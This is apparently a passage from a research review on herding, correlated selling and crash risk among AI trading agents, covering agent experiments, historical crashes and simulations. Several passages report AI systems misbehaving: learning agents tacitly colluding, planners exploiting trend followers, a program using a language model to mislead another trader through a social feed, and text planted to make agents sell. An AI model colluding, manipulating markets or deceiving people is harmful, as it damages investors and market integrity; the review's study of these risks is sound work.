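Seeing a colleague's post made an agent 6.8 percentage points more likely to repeat a new eight-word phrase from it (95% interval 1.7 to 11.8). Pairs of agents that could not see each other's posts still shared such a phrase 14% of the time, because they had received the same research or used the same templates. In this comparison, shared research and templates accounted for more of the matching wording than copying did.

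The same test found no clear effect on that morning's trades. Seeing a post raised the chance of a matching order by an estimated 2.4 percentage points from a base rate of 21%. The interval runs from −4.1 to 9.3, so an effect of several points is still possible.

Agents seem to have taken longer to influence each other's trading. One Opus agent posted a rule for halving its holding in a fund of chipmakers if the fund lagged the market, and all ten members of its group were using the rule by the next trading day. Only one agent in the other Opus groups ever used it.

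Communicating and isolated groups differed most clearly in selling. In isolated groups, between 14% and 53% of sales came within 30 minutes of another member's sale of the same share. In communicating groups the range was 40% to 91%, and for all four models the isolated group had the lowest figure. If communication made no difference, the isolated group would be lowest for all four models by chance once in 625 times. The researchers settled on their analysis after seeing interim results, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, but it is still the strongest in the study that communication makes agents act together. Automatic stop orders account for only 37 of the 314 closely timed sales in communicating groups.

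Convergence was costly for some groups. The DeepSeek group with shared notes and the Grok group with wake-up requests lost $17,418 and $19,748 respectively on chipmakers, with every member involved. The Grok group with shared notes had the highest return of all 20 groups. At least five of its members had written that their colleagues' shares were crowded or that they would not copy them. Agents that see what others hold can therefore use that information to choose different investments.

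Messages also spread mistakes. A DeepSeek agent mistook a news item about a seven-month-old attack for a report of a new one, and another agent repeated the error in its own notes about two minutes later. A third agent checked and published a correction within eight minutes. The first agent received the correction the next day, but three days later its notes still described the attack as new.

The experiment suggests that a shared model and common information can make agents converge fully without any copying, and that communication sometimes adds to the convergence. It cannot establish how much each factor contributes in general. The agents also delegated their research to a common set of models, so even groups running on different models shared part of their information.

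### Measuring herding from trades

Some trading programs are designed to copy other traders. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) describes one that watches profitable accounts on Polymarket, a prediction market whose trades are public, and repeats selected trades. On 18 trades that the program completed both in simulation and with real money, it lost about the same small amount in both cases, and the paper does not claim that the method is reliably profitable. The copying is certain here because the researchers wrote the program, but an outside observer would see only two accounts making the same trade.

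When only trades are visible, economists often use the Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure. It shows whether traders are on the same side of a share more often than chance would produce. As *Herding, Momentum, and Reversal in China's A-Share Market* (2026) sets it out, the measure for one share in one period is

H = |B/N − p| − AF,

where N is the number of trades in the share, B is how many were purchases, and p is the fraction of purchases among trades in all shares. AF is the average value that |B/N − p| would have if traders decided independently.

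Suppose half of all trades are purchases, but agents make eight purchases and two sales of one stock. The first term is |0.8 − 0.5| = 0.3. If ten traders acted independently, their proportion of purchases would differ from one half by 0.123 on average. This is AF, so H is 0.3 − 0.123 = 0.177. With six purchases and four sales, H is −0.023, which means the trades are slightly less one-sided than expected by chance. With 80 purchases and 20 sales, AF falls to 0.040 and H rises to 0.26, because chance is less likely to produce such a split in a larger group.

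If all ten agents buy, H is 0.377 whether nine copied the tenth or all ten share a model. The measure also misses agents that move in or out of the whole market together. If they sell every share they own, B/N, p and H are all zero. The Opus agents' rush into TSMC would also produce a low H. Their accounts began with only cash, so most trades on the first day had to be purchases and p would have been close to 1.

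*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents published in November, reports that none of the studies it reviewed had calculated this measure, or the correlation between agents' positions, for live agent trading. The overlap figures from Fayaz and colleagues are similar, but they describe simulated accounts. The survey notes that some public contests between trading agents record every trade on a blockchain, so the data for a first calculation already exist. The result would show how often agents trade on the same side, but explaining why would still require a log of what each agent had seen.

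## How correlated orders became market crashes

Many investors trade in the same direction on most days, and prices move by a percent or so. A crash requires sell orders that are large relative to the buyers available at that moment, and some traders who sell because the price has fallen. Speed also matters, because a fast enough fall can be over before new buyers arrive.

A market maker normally buys shares from one customer and sells them to another soon afterwards. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of attacks on trading agents, explains that this fails when the agents all sell within seconds, because the market maker then has nobody to sell to. If each of the thousand clients in the opening example sells $20,000 of the manufacturer's shares, the sales total $20 million. That hardly matters if $2 billion of the shares change hands every day, since it is only 1% of a day's trading,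 but it equals two full days of trading if the daily volume is $10 million.

### Adding up the rounds of selling

When traders sell because the price has fallen, their sales lower the price again and prompt more selling. The loop gain, κ, is the further price move that these reactions cause, as a share of the move they react to. If bad news lowers a price by 1% and κ is 0.5, the first round of selling lowers it by another 0.5%, the next by 0.25%, and so on. For an initial fall Δ, the total is

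S = Δ(1 + κ + κ² + κ³ + …).

Multiplying S by κ gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting one from the other leaves S − κS = Δ, so

S = Δ / (1 − κ).

The total is finite only if κ is below 1. At 1 or above, each round of selling is at least as large as the one before, and prices keep falling until the sellers run out of shares or something else changes.

| Loop gain κ | Total fall after a 1% shock | Rounds of selling before nine tenths of the fall is over |
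|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 5% | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20% | 44 |

The multiplier barely changes while κ is small. Raising κ from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the total fall from 1.1% to 1.25%, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the fall, from 5% to 10%. A market could therefore look stable for years while the number of traders with selling rules grew.

The formula does not include speed, but speed determines who can interrupt the process. If each round takes a day, 44 rounds take about two months, and pension funds have plenty of time to notice that shares are cheap. If each round takes a second, the fall is nearly over within a minute.

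Kohli breaks the loop gain into its causes:

κ = α × π × ε × (λ/D).

Here α is the agents' share of the market, π is the fraction of their money that follows a selling rule, ε is the amount sold under the rule for each unit the price falls, and λ/D is how far each unit sold moves the price. Because these factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the loop gain κ. Halving κ from 0.8 to 0.4 would cut the multiplier from 5 to about 1.7.

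### Why most spirals stop

In the formula, selling twice as much moves the price twice as far, but in real markets the effect grows more slowly. Traders have found that the price move is roughly proportional to σ√(Q/V), where σ is the share's daily volatility, Q is the order size and V is a normal day's trading volume. An order four times as large therefore moves the price only about twice as far.

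The square-root rule limits the spiral. Suppose a 1% fall makes agents sell enough to lower the price by another 1%. A 4% fall then makes them sell four times as much but lowers the price by only a further 2%. The total fall S after an initial shock Δ satisfies S = Δ + √S, with both measured in percent, so a 1% shock becomes a 2.6% fall and a 4% shock becomes a 6.6% fall. If impact were proportional to size, κ would be 1 and the fall would never end. Kohli notes that the loop gain shrinks as the backlog of unabsorbed sales grows, so a backlog a hundred times as large has a tenth of the gain.

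The protection weakens in a crisis because each sale's effect on the price is also proportional to volatility. If volatility doubles, the same order moves the price twice as far. The rule is also based mainly on orders that traders spread out over time while other investors kept trading normally, so it may not hold when buyers withdraw.

### October 1987: a shared selling rule

On Monday, 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage fall. Many big investors were using portfolio insurance, a formula meant to keep a fund above a minimum value by selling shares as prices fall. Suppose a $100 million fund must not drop below $80 million, and its formula allows it to hold three times the $20 million surplus above that minimum in shares, or $60 million. If the market falls 10%, the shares are worth $54 million and the fund $94 million. The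 surplus is now $14 million, so the formula allows only $42 million in shares, and the fund has to sell $12 million of them, a fifth of its original holding.

Kohli reports that such formulas governed between $60 billion and $90 billion. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan appointed to investigate the crash, calculated that after stocks fell about 10% in the week before it, the formulas required at least $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had completed less than $4 billion. Other traders could guess that more sales were coming, and some sold first. Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* also describes portfolio insurance as speeding up the crash, as initial losses led to further rounds of selling.

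The Dow regained more than half of the day's loss in the next two sessions, but took almost two years to pass its earlier peak. The crash also severely impaired trading, and the Federal Reserve took several steps to support the financial system, according to *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007).

Portfolio insurance is a weaker explanation for the size of the fall, because the insurers' sales that day came to well under 1% of the value of US shares. In 1990 the economists Gerard Gennotte and Hayne Leland proposed that other investors caused the rest of the fall. They could not tell a sale by formula from a sale by someone with bad news, so they took the falling price as a sign of bad news and sold or stopped buying. In 1992 Charles Jacklin and colleagues argued that the same mistake had inflated prices beforehand, when investors read the insurers' automatic purchases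 as a sign of confidence. In both explanations, the investors resemble Eyster and Rabin's naive agents, who treat every action as if it reflected private evidence.

In 1988, Richard Roll raised the stronger objection that shares had fallen in all 23 national markets he studied, by more than 20% in 19 of them, even though most of those markets had little or no portfolio insurance. The GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, blamed a mixture of economic, political, psychological and trading factors in *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988). Portfolio insurers' shared rule probably made the US crash faster and deeper, but it is unlikely to have started the worldwide fall.

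### August 2007: overlapping holdings

Quantitative equity funds use statistical rules to choose which shares to buy and which to sell short. By 2007 many of these funds held similar portfolios, although each had its own managers and models. In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) describe how forced selling by one or more large funds in August 2007 spread losses to other funds with no formal connection to them.

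A fund that closes such a portfolio sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it borrowed. This lowers the price of the shares it sells and raises the price of those it buys, so every fund with a similar portfolio loses on both. The funds had borrowed heavily, and some had to close positions to satisfy lenders or stay within loss limits, which moved the same prices further.

Most of what economists know about the episode comes from Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, who simulated a typical strategy because they could not see the funds' trades. The simulated strategy lost about 7% between Tuesday, 7 August and Thursday, 9 August, then made back about 6% on the Friday. With the amount of borrowing common at the time, a fund using it would have lost more than a quarter of its investors' money by the Thursday. Funds that sold that day missed the rebound. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies,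 rose on the Tuesday and Wednesday, so the trouble was not visible in the index on those days.

Khandani and Lo present the forced sale as a hypothesis, and nobody has publicly identified the first seller. They also simulated a market-making strategy, which lost money that week but made money before and after it. They infer that market makers began pulling back on 8 August, when the funds most needed buyers.

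This episode is the closest precedent for agents that share a model. The 50 Opus agents that bought TSMC in Fayaz and colleagues' experiment had the same kind of overlap in their holdings, on a tiny scale. Overlapping holdings cause no visible problem until one large holder has to sell.

### 6 May 2010: a large sale and fast traders

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a US mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis (futures contracts on the S&P 500) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell about 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis* (Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues, 2024) summarises the official investigation by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC.

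Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and hold only small positions. According to the regulators, they accumulated about 3,300 contracts and then began to sell as well, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised volume, and the program responded to higher volume by selling faster, so the feedback ran through volume as well as price.

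The E-mini fell about 5% in less than five minutes. At 2:45 p.m. the exchange paused trading in it for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. Some individual shares briefly traded for a cent, but by 3 p.m. most prices were back near their earlier levels. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts the temporary loss in market value at almost $1 trillion.

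The cause is still in dispute. *Little chance of US-style 'flash crash' in HK*, which Holland wrote a few days later, recounted that most early reports blamed a trader who had typed billions instead of millions. The regulators instead identified the mutual fund company's program as the trigger. The exchange objected that the program's order made up less than 9% of trading while it was active, and that more than half of it went through as prices were recovering. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty, but he had switched off his program shortly before the steepest part of the fall. AI Incident Database's *Incident 28* lists Sarao alongside Waddell & Reed (the mutual fund company) and Barclays Capital.

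Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, attribute the crash to similar algorithms executing similar strategies at the same time. Their evidence is a simulation, and the trading records suggest a different explanation. One program sold steadily for about 20 minutes, while the fast traders bought and resold within seconds. In a peer-reviewed analysis of those records, Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found that intermediaries "did not change their behavior as prices fell", as Aldridge and Krawciw put it. The fast traders' similar habits left them unable to absorb such a large order. Shared opinion therefore played a smaller part in this crash than in the other three episodes.

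### 23 April 2013: a trusted news account

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account posted a false report of two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The Dow fell by about 140 points, or 1%, within about two minutes, and the S&P 500 companies lost roughly $136 billion in value. The Associated Press and the White House quickly denied the report, and prices recovered within a few more minutes.

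Like the thousand advisers, these traders trusted a shared source. The market fell much less than in 2010 and recovered faster, probably because the claim was easy to check and nothing forced most holders to sell.

False news can do more damage to a single company. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) cite a fake press release from 2000 that cut the market value of Emulex, a maker of computer equipment, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Its shares lost about 60% before the exchange halted trading, and they regained most of the loss that day after the company denied the report.

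It is unclear how much of the 2013 fall came from programs that read the news. Many commentators blamed them, and in 2016 the media scholars Tero Karppi and Kate Crawford used the episode to examine how trading programs process social media. But people also read the tweet, and market makers may have withdrawn their offers to buy when prices moved. Settling the question would require a public reconstruction of the orders, like the one regulators produced for the 2010 crash.

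### What AI agents would add

Ng's 2026 taxonomy sorts AI-driven flash crashes into herding, error-cascade and disinformation crashes, according to Wang and Saxena. Each type has at least a partial precedent. The sales of 1987 and 2007 fit the herding type, and the false tweet fits the disinformation type. The 2010 crash resembles an error cascade, if a program that ignores the price counts as an error. Lincoln Booth, a law student at Oxford, writes in an article abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Booth on the Algorithmic Crowd* (2026) that the problem of correlated trading predates AI, though more advanced automated trading may amplify it.

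Herding by AI advisers would differ from the 1987 case mainly in who makes the orders similar and whether anyone can see it coming. In 1987 a few institutions chose a known formula, and the task force could work out how much they still had to sell. Kohli observes that AI advisers share a model chosen by millions of clients. Nobody has written down how that model will react to a 10% fall, and clients may not know that they have bought similar advice. Booth argues that UK rules can cover practices that firms can identify in advance, but do not clearly cover herding that emerges only when the systems trade.

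Errors could cascade through language as well as prices. In Fayaz and colleagues' experiment, one agent's misreading of the news spread to another, whereas the selling program of 2010 passed on no beliefs.

Disinformation could also become more precise. *Fake News, Real Crashes* warns that planted text can push many agents in the same direction at once, with no more effort than it takes to push a few. The false tweet also took the same effort however many people read it. But text planted for agents can include an instruction to sell as well as a false claim, whereas the hackers could only hope that readers would sell.

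Strategic coordination between agents does not fit neatly into Ng's three types. Aldridge and Krawciw review work by Winston Dou and others on trading agents that learn by trial and error, some of which learned to collude tacitly in simulations. Agents that plan ahead could also exploit investors who buy whatever is rising, by buying early to start a rise and selling once these trend-followers have joined in, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026). Human speculators have long tried this, but they usually have to agree on a plan or guess what their rivals will do. In some of the simulated markets, however, the agents failed to coordinate on riding a bubble, and prices were more stable as a result.

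Kohli also points out that Ng's taxonomy leaves out retail investors' agents and conversational advisers. These are becoming common, and Wang and Saxena report that the broker Robinhood had more than 150,000 agent-run trading accounts by September 2026. If the average account held $10,000, which is only a guess, the agents would control $1.5 billion. Portfolio insurers controlled at least 40 times as much in 1987, in a far smaller market. Agents with $1.5 billion could hardly bring down the whole market, but they could easily sell more of a thinly traded share than buyers would take.

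### Crashes blamed on AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Several articles blame AI agents for recent crashes, but as of early December 2026 nobody had established that agents caused one.

The most specific claim comes from CallSphere, a company with a commercial interest in AI agents. Its website describes a $500 million flash crash in March 2026, caused by trading agents, that left investors with $47 million in unrecovered losses. It also says that Caroline Crenshaw, as chair of the SEC, announced new rules in response on 15 March. That date was a Sunday, and Paul Atkins had chaired the SEC since April 2025. Wang and Saxena mention questions that members of Congress sent to Atkins as chair in June 2026. Such a crash would have led to exchange notices and news reports, but none have come to light, so the story remains unsupported.

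The cryptocurrency crash of October 2025 can be explained without language models. Prices dropped after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, and exchanges automatically closed the positions of traders whose losses had used up their collateral. Those sales pushed prices down further and triggered more closures. The 1987 crash had the same feedback loop with a different selling rule. AMBCrypto, a news site, instead blames the 2025 crash on AI bots that it says misread market signals and caused $19 billion of liquidations. It argues that agents with the same rules for protecting themselves will act together, which explains how they could cause a crash but does not show that they caused this one.

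People can also cause forced sales without AI agents. The trading disaster Aldridge and Krawciw examine in most detail is the forced sell-down of a $45 billion fund whose managers chose its investments themselves.

Official statements on AI agents have so far been warnings. In November 2026, for example, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

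The lack of an established case is only modest evidence that none has occurred. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, a paper on incident reporting, notes that databases of AI failures rely on volunteers and news reports and tend to miss market events. The databases had no entry for the plunge in Japanese and US shares on 5 August 2024, which the International Monetary Fund linked to algorithmic trading. Even a complete record of orders would not settle such cases, because it would show which account sold and when, but not whether a person, a fixed formula or a language model decided to sell.

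## Simulated markets of AI agents

Most of the evidence on how large numbers of AI agents would affect prices comes from simulations, since nobody has established that AI agents caused a crash. In some, language models make every trading decision, and the markets are usually small, often with one asset and a few dozen traders or fewer. Others use equations instead of language models, so a researcher can follow thousands of clients through years of trading, but the agents can only behave as the researcher assumed they would.

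### Agents that read the same documents

Many AI agents use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the most relevant ones to the model before it answers. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song (2026) varied how many of these documents a group of trading agents had in common, from none (an overlap of 0) to all (an overlap of 1). Every agent saw the same market data and had fixed, cautious risk limits, and none could communicate.

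As the overlap rose from 0 to 1, the average correlation between two agents' actions rose from 0.04 to 0.41. By the effective-number formula, a group of any size could then contain at most 2.4 independent opinions, down from 25. The agents' combined position also became more volatile, but they did not consistently earn more.

The agents all watched the same prices, yet their actions were almost uncorrelated until they also shared documents. Retrieved text may therefore be a more important source of correlation than market data, at least for agents like these.

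Song, who presented the study at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, concludes that shared information makes a system of agents fragile, but this goes further than the experiment supports. The agents traded on past cryptocurrency prices, which their orders could not change, so the results show that herding increased but not how it would affect prices. Ross and colleagues' simulated market provides better evidence of that effect because orders there moved the price. False commentary sent to every agent drove the price away from the asset's true value.

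### When prices stay close to value

The agents in Ross and colleagues' market received an estimate of the asset's value every round. In other experiments, agents must work out the value themselves and have a reason to consider what other traders will do.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated an experiment that economists had run with people in 2008. Six agents advise pension funds over 50 periods, and each forecasts the next period's price. The current price then depends on the average forecast:

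price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05.

Here 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the asset's value. If everyone forecasts 102, the price is 100. A price above 60 can therefore last only if the agents expect the excess to keep growing by 5% per period.

The agents are told the dividend and the interest rate, but not the formula or each other's forecasts. They earn more the closer their forecasts are to the price, and nothing if they miss it by more than 7. An agent that correctly calculates a value of 60 will still earn nothing if it forecasts 60 while the others forecast 102.

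Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models and counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300, five times the true value, for at least three periods. When all six agents ran on the same model, the price settled at the true value for some of the most advanced models. Some weaker models also avoided bubbles, though they did not forecast as a fully rational trader would. Other models produced bubbles like those in the human experiment.

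Markets that mixed models were harder to predict. With the same mixture, prices could settle at the true value in one run and form repeated bubbles in the next. Bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the agents ran on models that produced bubbles in markets of their own. Advanced models contributed to this by starting to follow trends when they traded among agents that did, which could raise their profits but also make prices more volatile. A company that tested its agent only among copies of that agent could therefore see a calm market and learn little about how the agent would behave among others.

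In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) let agents trade shares in an auction. Each share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per period, and cash earned 5% interest, so a share was worth 0.7/0.05 = 14. A buyout at the end of the experiment kept this value constant. Most markets had 20 agents all running on the same model, which was one of 14, and others had 12 agents on each of two models.

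The agents expected recent price rises to continue, and their trades matched their stated expectations more closely than human investors' trades usually do. People often fail to act on their forecasts because of inertia, inattention or trading costs. That failure may limit how much a shared mistake affects prices, but these agents mostly acted on their forecasts. During bubbles, their written plans described chasing momentum and riding the bubble, so at least some of them were speculating on other traders' behaviour. Bubbles were smaller when instructions discouraged such habits and larger when instructions encouraged them. Hansen and Lee similarly found that a short instruction could make models herd.

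Prices can also be wrong when there is nothing to speculate on. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs (2026)* studied a simple double auction, in which buyers and sellers make offers until they agree on prices. Markets of people usually converge on the price that balances supply and demand, but markets of language models did so less well.

A simulation's design can also create correlation. Ross and colleagues gave all their agents the same starting cash and shares, so the agents tended to run out of one or the other at around the same time. The researchers identify this as the main source of common behaviour across model families in their market. Real clients hold different portfolios, which should weaken the effect.

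### Kohli's model of AI advisers

Some designs combine both kinds of simulation. Wang and Saxena propose measuring how language models respond to shocks and putting those responses into an equation-based market. Their market has one stock worth $100 a share, and value traders buy 80 shares per second for every dollar the price falls below that. If agents sell 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 per second, the price has to fall about $2.50 before the value traders buy as fast as the agents sell. If each agent held 300 shares, 400 agents would be enough to sell that many.

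Kohli uses equations throughout to model thousands of clients whose AI advisers trade 20 large US shares. Each adviser goes through four steps a day.

The adviser first estimates each share's expected return. Part of the estimate is common to all language models, part is specific to the adviser's provider, and 40% of the variation comes from the client's circumstances. The adviser also expects recent returns to continue to some extent.

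Each client has a long-term target of between 30% and 90% in shares, and the adviser then tilts the portfolio towards the shares it favours. It updates these tilts only when the client starts a conversation. Clients have a 10% chance of doing so after a day with no price change and a 55% chance after a move three times the usual size, because people check their investments when markets are turbulent.

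An automatic risk check then runs whether or not the client has said anything. Half the advisers limit volatility. If a client has 60% in shares and the estimated volatility of shares doubles from 20% to 40% a year, the rule cuts the holding to 30%. In addition, 30% of advisers halve a client's holdings once the portfolio has fallen more than 15% from its peak.

Finally, the adviser places all the orders on the same day. The orders join a backlog that other investors have not yet absorbed, and the price moves in proportion to the square root of that backlog. About 5% of the backlog clears each day.

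Kohli sampled the underlying share returns from 8,312 trading days between 1990 and 2022, in blocks of about 20 days to preserve calm and turbulent periods. Kohli used the same provider market shares and similarity between models as in the estimate of the effective number of opinions, and set market turnover at 100% a year. At that rate, if agents owned 5% of the market and sold a tenth of their holdings, their sales would equal about one and a quarter days of normal trading.

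The main measure of danger is "synchronized liquidation at risk". Kohli separates the part of each price that results from the agents' trading, calculates its change over every five-day period, and reports the loss that only the worst 1% of periods reach or exceed. A value of 141 basis points means that the agents' trading lowers the market by at least 1.41% in one five-day period in a hundred.

### Adoption raises losses, but concentration does not

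This loss was 62 basis points when agents held 1% of the market, 141 at 5% and 216 at 15%, so a fifteenfold increase in adoption made it about three and a half times as large. Each figure is an average of three runs. In another set of runs with apparently the same settings, the loss at 5% was 195 basis points, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact values.

Ordinary volatility barely changed, from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% when they held 15% of the market, so a regulator who monitored only volatility would probably miss the risk.

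Speed also made a difference. Kohli compared the AI advisers with a traditional automated service that used the same views but reviewed each client about once a month, on staggered dates. Losses were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large under the AI advisers, depending on adoption. The size of this effect is uncertain, since the ratio at 5% adoption was 1.82 ± 0.79.

Kohli tested how the agents might have affected past crises by replaying actual share prices with the agents holding 10% of the market. They deepened the 2020 fall of about 40% by 8.6 percentage points. In the 2008 replay, they made the lowest point slightly less severe because they sold early and began to buy back before prices reached the bottom. The results suggest that fast crashes are the main danger in the model.

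Losses changed very little, and if anything fell, when advisers went from having completely independent views to sharing a single provider. This was unexpected because advisers with the same provider have similar views, which could make losses grow as more clients use that provider. Provider concentration also did not help predict later losses across 240 simulated markets with varied settings.

Kohli attributes this to how agents act on their views. An adviser that likes one share buys it and sells another. If millions of advisers agree, those two prices can move a long way, but the market as a whole hardly changes. For the whole market to fall, agents have to reduce their total holdings of shares, and in this model they do so mainly because of the risk rules. Those rules respond to the same volatility whichever company supplied the language model.

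This conclusion depends on two features of the design. First, the agents mostly compare shares with one another, whereas a real language model could predict trouble across the whole economy and advise every client to sell everything. Second, the risk rules are fixed formulas that do not depend on the provider. If language models chose how to react to falling prices, copies of one model might all react alike, and concentration could then make market-wide selling worse. The agents in Kohli's model also never see each other's decisions, so it cannot show the effect of agents copying one another.

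### False information at one provider

Kohli tested a shared alarm directly by making some or all of the agents too pessimistic about returns for five days, an error that could represent a compromised data feed or a misreading of the news. Kohli then compared each market with an identical one without the error.

| Agents that received the false information | Largest resulting fall in the market (basis points) |
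|---|---|
| One provider with about 80% of agents | 105 |
| One provider with 40% of agents | 67 |
| One of ten equal providers | 19 |
| All agents, with today's consumer market shares | 122 |
| All agents, with ten equal providers | 128 |

When the error affected only one provider, the damage grew with that provider's share of the agents, so concentration matters a great deal if one company's model fails, even though it did not affect losses in the earlier runs. When the error affected all the agents, dividing them among ten providers did not reduce the damage. The false report in the opening example is this second kind of error, because all thousand advisers read the same feed. Provider diversity would protect their clients only if some providers' models were less likely to treat the report as true.

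### Which results depend on price impact

Kohli found that losses grow with roughly the square root of adoption, largely because price impact in the simulation follows a square-root rule. Kohli also ran a version in which price impact was proportional to the amount sold and every agent had an automatic risk rule. Losses then rose almost in proportion to the agents' share, from 308 basis points at 5% to 1,052 at 20%. Even in that market, the estimated loop gain was only 0.06, so most of the loss came from agents selling at the same time, and little came from further selling in response to the falling price.

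The slight fall in losses under a concentrated market also depends on the square-root rule. Suppose agents have been moving money from share B to share A. A has a backlog of purchases equal to one day's volume, and B has an equal backlog of sales, so A's price is one unit too high and B's is one unit too low. The risk rules then make agents sell a fifth of a day's volume of each. A's excess shrinks to √0.8 = 0.89 and B's shortfall grows to √1.2 = 1.10, so the two prices fall by about 0.10 on average. Without the earlier backlogs, both would have fallen by √0.2 = 0.45. Concentrated views create larger backlogs of this kind, which reduce the price fall when agents sell the whole market. Under proportional impact, the average fall would be the same with or without the backlogs, and in Kohli's runs with that rule the effect of concentration was indistinguishable from zero. In the runs under both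 rules, concentration did not raise market-wide losses.

The size of the losses is much less certain than their direction. At 5% adoption, halving the strength of price impact gave a loss of 93 basis points, and raising it by half gave a loss of 309 basis points. The results depend even more on the assumption that buyers remain available. When Kohli let sales move prices up to twice as far during turbulent periods, losses rose moderately to 247 basis points. When the limit was three times as far, one of three simulated markets collapsed completely. Kohli's conclusion that spirals stop by themselves therefore holds only while enough buyers stay in the market.

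The model represents other investors only through the price-impact formula. It leaves out those who would limit the damage by buying when agents have pushed prices too low, and those who could increase it by selling ahead of the agents to profit from their predictable behaviour.

### Speculators who exploit trend followers

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated traders that profit from others' predictable behaviour. Knowledge at Wharton described the work in October 2026, and *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) explains how the traders learn. Each trader is a learning algorithm, not a language model. It keeps a table of the expected profit from every action in every market situation, and updates the table after each trade. At first it often tries actions at random, and later it relies more on what has worked.

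In a first set of experiments, these traders learned to trade less aggressively on their private information, which kept profits high for all of them. When there was little random trading in the market, they used a price trigger. Each held back as long as the price stayed within a certain range, and all of them traded aggressively if it moved outside, so a trader that stopped holding back would lose profits. When there was a lot of random trading, they held back because some aggressive trades had lost money by bad luck and they had stopped trying them. Goldstein calls this second mechanism "artificial stupidity".

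In a second set of experiments, the traders could plan by anticipating how a trade today would affect later prices. The market also contained trend followers. When good news raised the asset's value, the planners bought more than the news justified. The rising price attracted trend followers, and the planners sold to them before the price returned to the asset's value. The same method works in reverse after bad news.

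The planners could not communicate, which makes such a scheme hard to sustain. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou (2026) identifies two obstacles. Once the price is far too high, each planner has an incentive to sell before the others. And if no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing a planner that deviated. The planners still learned a series of price triggers that kept them coordinated, provided that trend following was strong enough.

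The trend followers show how others can exploit correlated deference. They all rely on the price, treating a rise as a sign that other traders know something, and the planners can influence the price by trading. As *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets (2026)* notes, De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann had already shown that rational speculators may amplify the trades of investors who chase prices. The simulations further show that learning programs can discover this strategy without anyone having designed it or agreed to it.

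Goldstein argues that experiments with algorithms apply to real markets more readily than experiments with people, because being in a laboratory does not itself change how an algorithm behaves. But the simulated market still differs from a real one. A simulated trader can practise against the same kinds of opponents for as long as the researchers like, while real opponents, such as trend followers, may run out of money or change their strategy after losing.

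Trading programs can learn to manipulate social media as well as prices. Ren and colleagues describe a simulation in which a trading program controlled a language model that posted on a social feed. The program learned to mislead another trader who relied on the feed's sentiment, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

AI advisers could easily be victims of such strategies. Ouyang and Sui's agents expected price rises to continue. Kohli cites a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues that found that language models' return forecasts extrapolate recent returns about three times as strongly as people's do. In Kohli's own model, tripling the agents' tendency to extrapolate did not increase market-wide losses, but that model contains no speculators to exploit this tendency.

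## Safeguards that preserve diversity and independence

Correlated deference can arise through copying, shared sources, shared models and synchronized selling. Blocking one of these routes leaves the others open, so the proposed safeguards need a separate test against each.

### Collecting judgements before agents see each other's

One protection against copying is to make every agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's, and to combine those first answers whatever the agents say later. At Estimize, hiding other people's forecasts from forecasters made the average forecast more accurate. In the groups of five that Cho and colleagues tested, agents that answered alone were much less likely to all agree on a wrong answer, but also less likely to all agree on the right one. Committing early therefore mainly prevents false confidence. It also requires a second round of computing if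 the agents are to discuss the question afterwards.

A platform can get a similar benefit by delaying the display of earlier decisions or popularity counts. If the purchasing agents, whose tests of a new supplier are right 70% of the time, each see all earlier decisions, the eventual cascade is right 75.3% of the time. If the platform hides the record from the first nine agents and then publishes their verdicts, the majority of the nine is right 90% of the time, and every later agent can do at least that well. Hiding the record lowers the accuracy of each of the nine by at most about five percentage points. A permanent ban on counts would impose that loss on every agent and prevent later agents from using what the early ones had learned.

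The platform can do better still by letting the results determine the length of the delay. Suppose it hides the record until approvals lead rejections by four, or the reverse. With q as the accuracy of each test, the leading verdict is then right with probability

q⁴ / (q⁴ + (1 − q)⁴),

which is 96.7% when q is 0.7. This takes an average of 9.3 agents, hardly more than the fixed delay, because the platform stops early when the tests agree and continues when they conflict. On average, only 1.3 of those agents reach a verdict that the earlier tests would have told them to reverse.

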